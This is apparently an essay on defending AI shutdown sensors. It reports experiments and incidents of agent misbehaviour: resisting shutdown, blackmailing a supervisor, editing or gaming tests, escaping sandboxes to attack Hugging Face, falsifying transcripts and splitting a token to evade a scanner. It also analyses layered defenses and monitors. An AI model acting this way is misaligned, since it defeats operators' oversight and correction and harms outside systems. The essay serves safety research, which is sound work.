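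In the signed tests, models complied most often when they learned that the team had cancelled the task and would not use their changes. This suggests that they were mainly trying to complete their work, because cancellation removes the point of finishing it. On SWE-bench, non-compliance also rose from 0.3% near the start of a task to 1.2% near the end, when a little more work might complete it. The other two collections did not show this rise.

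Operators can't count on an agent to say that it is refusing to shut down. Only 17% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench formally postponed or refused the shutdown. Most of the others issued the next command for the task. Operators therefore have to check whether the agent has stopped.

*ShutdownMod* measures compliance with requests that an agent has already received, and none of its tests gave an agent a chance to tamper with a sensor. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could score perfectly by manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop. Thorstad recounts an experiment of that kind, in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. If the threat had worked, Claude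 would have had no shutdown request to disobey.

The models may also have behaved better because they recognized that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The SWE-chat figure was close to the 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from real use, so SWE-chat is probably the best guide to ordinary behavior. Four of the seven models complied every time in the SWE-chat tests, while Qwen failed to comply 6.1% of the time.

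### Hidden tests, locked tests and permission to stop

Experiments on cheating in programming tasks more directly compare restricting an agent's access with changing its instructions. Programmers write automated tests to check whether code does what it should. People rely on test results as they rely on sensor readings, and an agent can tamper with either to get a favorable result.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered such tests so that they contradicted the written description of the task. In one task, the correct answer was 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer it expected, changed the meaning of "equal" so that every comparison succeeded, or counted how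 often the test called their code and varied the answer.

On simple tasks, changing the instructions greatly reduced cheating. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to follow the description and pass all the tests without modifying them, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the description. The same change reduced o3's cheating rate from above 85% to 33%.

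Stricter instructions helped much less on harder tasks that involved many files. The table shows how four changes affected cheating on those tasks.

| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, with a much smaller effect on Opus 4.1 |
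| Tests the agent could read but not change | A partial reduction, largest for models that usually edited the tests |
| Tests the agent could not see | Near zero |

Hiding the tests worked best, but it also made the agents worse at the original, solvable versions of the tasks. The loss of performance should be smaller with a shutdown sensor, because an agent rarely needs its reading. The result is also weak evidence of what the agents were trying to do, because Zhong and colleagues measured cheating by whether an agent passed. An agent that tried to cheat against hidden tests and failed would count as honest.

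Making the tests read-only blocked one of the four methods. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful attempts on one set of the harder tasks, so the restriction blocked their main method. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time, and could switch to another when one was unavailable. Locking a shutdown sensor's software likewise leaves another way to tamper if the agent can still affect what the sensor measures.

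Agents that were given the option to call for a human kept the same access as before. An agent called for a human by submitting a set phrase, and the software then immediately ended its run. GPT-5 and o3 usually took this option once it was an approved way to finish. An acceptable way to stop makes the honest choice more attractive, so an agent gains less by tampering. Opus 4.1 responded less strongly, so developers need to test such an option on each model.

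Newer models can follow a specific prohibition reliably. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) left the graders' tests and a hidden solution where the agent could read them and compared four versions of the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol read these files in 15.9% of runs with the first version, 5.7% with the second, and none with the third or the fourth, which told it not to read the folder containing them.

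Other models found gaps in that prohibition. GLM-5.2 ran the files in the folder, then reasoned that this might be allowed because the instruction only mentioned reading them. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied one of the graders' input files out of the folder. A list of forbidden actions can therefore be incomplete, just like a list of blocked routes.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) classifies any prohibited change to the tests as cheating, even if the agent's final answer is correct. This definition is more useful for shutdown sensors than one based only on the final answer, because a blinded sensor gives correct readings until someone presses the button.

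### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on several of its models. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around this isolation and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

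Two staff members from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

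The agents could all reach the same service for installing software, so their sandboxes shared a weakness. OpenAI had tested the setup, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service. Compromising this one component undermined the separation between hundreds of sandboxes, which is the problem of sensors with a shared weakness on a larger scale.

Closing the known routes worked only briefly. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased an earlier message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new message board and another way onto the internet. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join in if they had a harder task or were allowed to reason for longer. That fits the argument that a capable agent with something to gain will keep searching for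 an open route.

Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete honestly. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says that its agents rarely gave up, and lists the lack of a safe way to stop among the causes. The company has since expanded training that rewards models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

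The agents seem to have been mainly trying to fool the automated scorer. They had worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking into the programs. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they got each string. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never implemented the check on how strings were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

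The agents believed that the scorer would catch them, but they still wanted a passing score, so they tried to defeat the check. In the decision rule, a higher chance of detection makes an attempt less attractive, but it also increases the value of finding a way around the detector. If searching for one takes the agent little effort, adding a detection measure can increase tampering.

Some agents learned to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, making them show one output when the command had produced another or had never run. METR found this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed, and every case it noticed was a small test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's account, because METR found the false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Falsifying transcripts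 was the closest the agents came to tampering with a sensor, because it altered a report that others would use to judge them.

In many cases, the agents also knew that they were breaking the rules. Their instructions made clear that they should use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. METR found that the agents often recognized the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task, and that ethical concerns only rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. Agents given a general instruction to respect the operators' wishes could have used the same reasoning to ignore it.

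Self-preservation does not explain this behavior well. METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents. One that could have kept working for much longer agreed to end its run early to do so. Agents like these might accept their own shutdown but could still disable a shutdown sensor to keep the rest of the group running. Training for neutrality removes an agent's preference about how long it runs, but would not by itself remove its preference for a higher score.

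METR asked AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and the models classified 97 of them as showing an interest in the scorer. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Most of its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident. METR could not query the internal research model behind most of the attack.

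OpenAI traced part of the behavior to training. When it reviewed that research model's training runs, it found cases where agents had earned rewards by exploiting weaknesses in their environment. This became more common as training went on. So an instruction not to tamper has to counteract behavior that training has already rewarded.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised outside systems in the same kind of test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company used the software and standing instructions from its commercial products instead of a simpler research setup. Zhong and colleagues found a much smaller effect from stricter instructions on hard programming tasks. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so its experiments don't show how much each contributed.

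Even a hundredfold reduction may be too small when a company runs many agents at once. If 700 agents would otherwise join an attack, about seven still would. In July, a single agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. Better instructions can make such agents rare, but the damage the remaining few can do depends on what they can reach.

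## What layered defenses add when the incentive design may be flawed

Designers who try to remove an agent's reason to tamper may make a mistake, for example by omitting an arrow from a causal diagram or training the agent in too few situations. The agent may then still gain by blinding its shutdown sensor, and only the sensor's own protection is left to prevent this. Defense in depth means building several protective layers so that the others can hold if one fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain this approach with the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Each layer is a slice with holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. They favor layering because they doubt that any single technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

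*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) proposed layered defenses because a capable AI might find unknown flaws in any one component. In its design, the AI can attack an outer layer only after breaking the layers inside it. The paper treats routes that skip layers as more critical because they reduce the effective depth of the defense. An agent that talks its operator out of pressing the shutdown button takes such a route, because it bypasses every sensor and seal.

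AI companies now use the same approach. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defense in depth among the company's core principles and cites aerospace and nuclear power as models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's two lines of defense against a model that knowingly acts against its developers' intent. Developers first try to train a model that doesn't do this. Because they expect training to fail in some cases, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

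Unlike Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, this approach does not require defenses to withstand an arbitrarily capable AI. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort put into them. If that holds, developers can prepare for the next few steps in capability and postpone work on later ones.

### What a barrier does behind an incentive design

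A barrier around a shutdown sensor stops agents below some level of capability, whatever their goals. If the incentive design has failed, the barrier keeps the sensor working until the agent becomes capable enough to get past it.

A barrier can also expose a failure in the incentive design. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token in the model's first attempt and blocked it. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program ran. It wrote in its comments to the user that it did this to get around the scanner. Without the scanner, the model would have had no reason to disguise the token, and its use of the token might have looked like ordinary work.

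Catching the agent helps only if operators do it before the agent succeeds. Suppose that on each attempt the operators catch the agent with probability 0.07, the agent gets through unnoticed with probability 0.03, and otherwise nothing happens. If it keeps trying, its chance of getting through before they catch it is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.07) = 0.3.

A barrier can also supply something that some incentive designs need. Thornley's neutral agent reliably allows shutdown only if resisting leaves it worse off, and a barrier can ensure that it does. In the simplest case even a tiny loss is enough, so the same barrier can last much longer when the incentive design works than when it doesn't.

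### How long a barrier lasts

A defense's safety margin is how much further capability can rise, or how much time can pass, before the defense fails. The decision rule can be used to measure it. With G = 100, L = 50 and p = 0.6, the agent tampers once the cost of an attempt, C, falls below 60 − 20 = 40. If the barrier sets C at 400, C can fall tenfold before the defense fails.

To turn that into time, builders need to measure how fast agents improve. METR uses the task time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

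Suppose the cost of an attack halves each time the horizon doubles. The cost then falls tenfold after log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings, which take about 12 months at 3.6 months each. A tenfold margin therefore lasts about 12 months, a hundredfold margin about 24 and a thousandfold margin about 36, so each further year requires another tenfold increase in cost. The table shows how long a tenfold margin lasts under other assumptions.

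| Assumption | How long a tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and cost halves each time | 12 months |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months | 23 months |
| Horizon doubles every 1.8 months | 6 months |
| Cost halves only at every second doubling | 24 months |
| Cost falls to a quarter at each doubling | 6 months |
| A new idea cuts the cost tenfold at once | No time |

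*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives METR's older estimate as seven months and predicts that the faster pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. The pace could also increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 3.6-month figure may already reflect some of that acceleration.

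The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would move the 12 months to about 11 or 13. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If builders expect a barrier to hold until agents reach a particular horizon, an error of that size moves the date by more than four months.

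The link between AI time horizon and the work an attack requires is much weaker. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal increases in horizon may therefore reduce the work of an attack by different amounts. These reductions can be very uneven. Claude's attack on the HAWK signature scheme, for example, halved the work of recovering a key 26 times in less than three days. At one halving every 3.6 months, the same reduction would have taken nearly eight years.

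Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam compares extrapolations from METR's data with the lengths of task that models complete 80% of the time inside AI companies. The extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations predict. Barriers would last longer if tampering is more like real work than like benchmark tasks. But an attack on a sensor's software has a clear test of success, as METR's tasks do, so it is more prudent to use the faster estimate, based on METR's data, for software. Both estimates are of little help in predicting how quickly an agent learns to persuade a technician.

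The calculation also assumes that p and G stay fixed. If p rises to 0.9 while the cost is falling, the agent tampers once C falls below 85, and the margin shrinks from 12 months to about 8. If G rises to 1,000, the agent tampers at once, because 600 − 20 is already more than 400.

Builders therefore need to test the barrier as well as follow the trend. Shah and colleagues propose control evaluations, in which a red team prompts or retrains the model to attempt harm and the developers see how far it gets. In tests against human attackers, they also give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defenses. A sensor that withstands the current model with such help has some margin against more capable models, though it is hard to estimate how many months of progress that margin covers. The agents' capabilities are also becoming difficult to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that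 its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### Using the time

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that delaying a failure can do harm. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk four feet above the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling, so giving it to her makes the fall worse. Likewise, if an AI system is certain to fail, and a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, a safety measure that postpones the first failure makes things worse.

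If a barrier delays tampering with a shutdown sensor by a year, the agent that gets through will have about ten times the task horizon at the current pace of progress. Suppose tampering would do 1 unit of damage today and 10 units a year later. The barrier then reduces expected damage only if the operators have more than a 90% chance of finding and fixing the flawed incentive design during that year. If the damage would only double, they need a chance above 50%.

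Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than danger grows, because safety measures depend on fallible bottlenecks, including the people who program them and the devices that cut the power. That warning is fair for a shutdown system, which consists largely of such bottlenecks. But the argument assumes that failure is certain, and a barrier that backs up an incentive design may never face an agent that wants to get past it. A barrier that reveals tampering attempts also lets people learn from small failures instead of waiting for a large one.

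OpenAI's handling of its long-running model is an example of using the time. In one test, the model had instructions to post results only to the messaging service Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted the results to a public GitHub repository. Earlier models had given up in that situation. OpenAI found such incidents by monitoring the model's limited internal use, and paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then restored limited access.

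Pausing training can also give a developer more time, because its own agents don't improve during the pause. Mowshowitz quotes a report that OpenAI stopped training its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. OpenAI said these would include stronger sandboxes, isolation from the internet and more monitoring of training runs. Two weeks is about an eighth of a 3.6-month doubling period, so a pause that short is useful mainly when people already know what to fix.

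Preparing another training method is therefore as important as delaying tampering. Dung and Mai suggest keeping alternatives in reserve, such as Thornley's neutrality training, which developers could adopt if resistance to shutdown becomes a major problem. A barrier that lasts a year will help developers make that switch only if the new method can be ready within the year.

### When one cause defeats both layers

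Suppose an incentive design has a 0.1 chance of being flawed, and the barrier has a 0.3 chance of failing against an agent that tries to get past it. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If any flaw in the incentive design also defeats the barrier, the chance is 0.1, and the barrier adds nothing. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, with ten layers that each have a 0.1 chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but still 0.1 if the layers always fail together.

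Real layers probably fall in between. In the table, a proportion of flawed incentive designs have a cause that also defeats the barrier, and the barrier has its usual 0.3 chance of failing against the rest.

| Flawed designs whose cause also defeats the barrier | Chance that both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.030 |
| 25% | 0.048 |
| 50% | 0.065 |
| All | 0.100 |

When 50% of causes are shared, halving the barrier's failure rate for causes that are not shared lowers the total from 0.065 to about 0.058. Halving the proportion of shared causes instead lowers it to 0.048, so in this example making the layers more different helps more than strengthening the barrier.

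A sudden rise in capability could cause both layers to fail. The agent might find a way through the barrier and also a way to gain from tampering that the designers left out of their causal diagram. Both layers could also fail if the same engineers design them and underestimate the agent each time.

An AI monitor may also link the layers, because it could cooperate with the agent it is supposed to watch. Shah and colleagues suggest testing monitors on invented examples of bad behavior that closely resemble real records, so that a monitor can't tell which reports matter. They also suggest rewording the agent's outputs and removing irrelevant details before the monitor reads them, which leaves the agent fewer ways to signal the monitor.

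Running many copies of one model creates a similar problem even if the barriers are independent, because all the copies share any flaw in the incentive design. If the design is flawed and ten copies each attack a separate barrier at the same moment, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, so the total risk rises from 0.03 to 0.097. If the copies instead try one after another, and the operators catch every failed attempt and stop all the copies at the first one, damage can begin only if the first attempt succeeds, so the total risk is 0.03 again. A company that runs many agents therefore benefits greatly from being able to stop them all quickly.

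### Failures that alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit current training methods. They train a model on feedback from people, on feedback from another AI, or under a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai judged that all three could fail in the same five conditions:

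- AI abilities become extreme or rise in a sudden jump.
- The model learns to feign good behavior early in training.
- Narrow training on something harmful, such as writing insecure code, spoils its behavior in general.
- Judging the model's work is no easier than doing it.
- Good behavior in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

Representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal activity, had only two of these weaknesses: early deception and unsafe behavior in new situations. AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, shared only the second, so Dung and Mai consider combining the two techniques promising. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable to unsafe behavior in new situations.

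These judgments are based on theory. Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory, and a different list of conditions could change the pattern. They left neutrality training for later work. They also set aside monitoring and similar controls, but considered them promising because they work so differently from the techniques they compared.

Neutrality training and training to obey shutdown instructions could both fail in an unfamiliar situation, but a wire mesh around a sensor does not depend on how the agent generalizes from its training. Suppose one trained safeguard fails with probability 0.1. In half of those cases, a second trained safeguard fails for the same reason, and in the other half it has a 0.2 chance of failing. The two fail together with probability 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.06. Replacing the second safeguard with an independent barrier that fails with probability 0.3 would lower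 this to 0.03. Dung and Mai advise researchers to favor techniques that fail differently, often even over more reliable ones that share weaknesses.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, also argues against choosing one layer of defense over another. Checks on an agent's actions cannot fully undo the effects of false information it has already taken in, and limits on its actions are still needed even when that information is better checked. By the same reasoning, an agent with a sound incentive design will keep running if someone else has cut the sensor's wire, and a perfect sensor cannot help if the operator has been misled.

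### Complacency

People who trust a barrier may take less care with everything behind it. Scott Sagan examined this kind of problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. He argued that adding guards could reduce security, but acknowledged that his argument shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still improve security substantially.

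The joint-risk calculation gives a rough idea of how much complacency would cancel a barrier's benefit. An independent barrier with a 0.3 chance of failure reduces the total risk from 0.1 to 0.03. If the builders become careless and the chance of a flawed incentive design rises to 0.4, the total risk is 0.12, which is worse than having no barrier. The break-even point is about 0.33, so the builders would have to become more than three times as likely to make a mistake. If half the flaws also defeat the barrier, the break-even point falls to about 0.15, so a modest loss of care would cancel the benefit.

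Arbital's rule is to design an AI's goals before its barriers. A company can apply it by having one group judge the incentive design as if there were no barrier, and another test the barrier against an agent that is trying to tamper. Shah and colleagues make a similar separation in the safety cases they describe, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Some rest on supervisors catching harmful actions in time, and others on training having given the system the intended goal. They note that the second kind is hard to support, because nobody knows how to show that training has covered enough of the situations the system will meet.

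### Motives that stay hidden

An agent that would gain by tampering but expects to fail leaves the sensor alone, just like an agent with nothing to gain. A strong barrier can therefore hide a flawed incentive design until the agent is capable enough to succeed.

Suppose 10% of designs are flawed. During a trial, an agent with a flawed design sets off an alarm 50% of the time, and an agent with a sound design does so by accident 1% of the time. An alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 85%, and a quiet trial lowers it to about 5%. If the barrier looks so strong that an agent with a flawed design sets off the alarm only 5% of the time, a quiet trial lowers the chance only to about 9.6%, so the operators learn almost nothing from it.

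Removing the barrier would show whether the agent wants to tamper, but only by letting it succeed. A safer test gives the agent a sensor that looks easy to blind, while a second sensor that it doesn't know about keeps working. The visible weakness raises the agent's estimate of p, the probability that tampering succeeds, and so makes an attempt more likely, while the hidden sensor still lets people shut the agent down. Visible defenses are better for deterring tampering and hidden ones for exposing it, so a shutdown system needs some of each. The test will fail if the agent suspects a trap, which is a serious limitation because many test transcripts are easy to recognize as tests.

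### Correcting only what gets caught

Developers who catch an agent tampering will usually discard or retrain it. Either response can leave them with agents whose tampering is harder to catch, like the agent that learned to evade the tampering detector in experiments by Uesato and colleagues.

The table follows 1,000 hypothetical versions of an agent. Of these, 900 are sound, 80 tamper clumsily and 20 tamper carefully. A detector catches 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the careful ones. The last column gives the expected number of flawed versions that the same detector would miss in a further check.

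| | Sound | Clumsy | Careful | Missed in a further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 80 | 20 | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) |
| After discarding those caught | 900 | 8 | 18 | 17 of 926 (1.8%) |
| After retraining those caught, if half become sound and half become careful | 937 | 8 | 55 | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |

Discarding the versions that the detector catches reduces the proportion of flawed versions from 10% to 2.8%, but the group is less safe than this suggests. Operators who assumed that the detector still missed 26% of flawed versions, as it did at the start, would expect about 0.7% of all versions to escape detection, when the actual figure is 1.8%. Retraining also reduces the proportion of flawed versions, to 6.3%, but nearly doubles the proportion that would escape detection. The retraining result depends on the invented assumption that half of the retrained versions learn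 to be careful, and few developers could say what the real figure is.

Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor as a training signal may teach a system to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it. They also suggest that a monitor that flags a bad behavior only half the time is probably good enough for developers to train the behavior away, or to recognize that the system is misaligned. The outcome depends on which cases the monitor misses. If it misses half of them at random, correcting the ones it catches will also discourage the rest, because they are the same behavior. But if it always misses one method of tampering, correction will push the agent toward that method.

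A developer can learn which of these is happening by keeping one detector out of training and testing the agent on tampering methods that training never covered. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones low in severity. The replays covered situations OpenAI already knew about, whereas the agents in its July hacking test exploited flaws that were new to the company.
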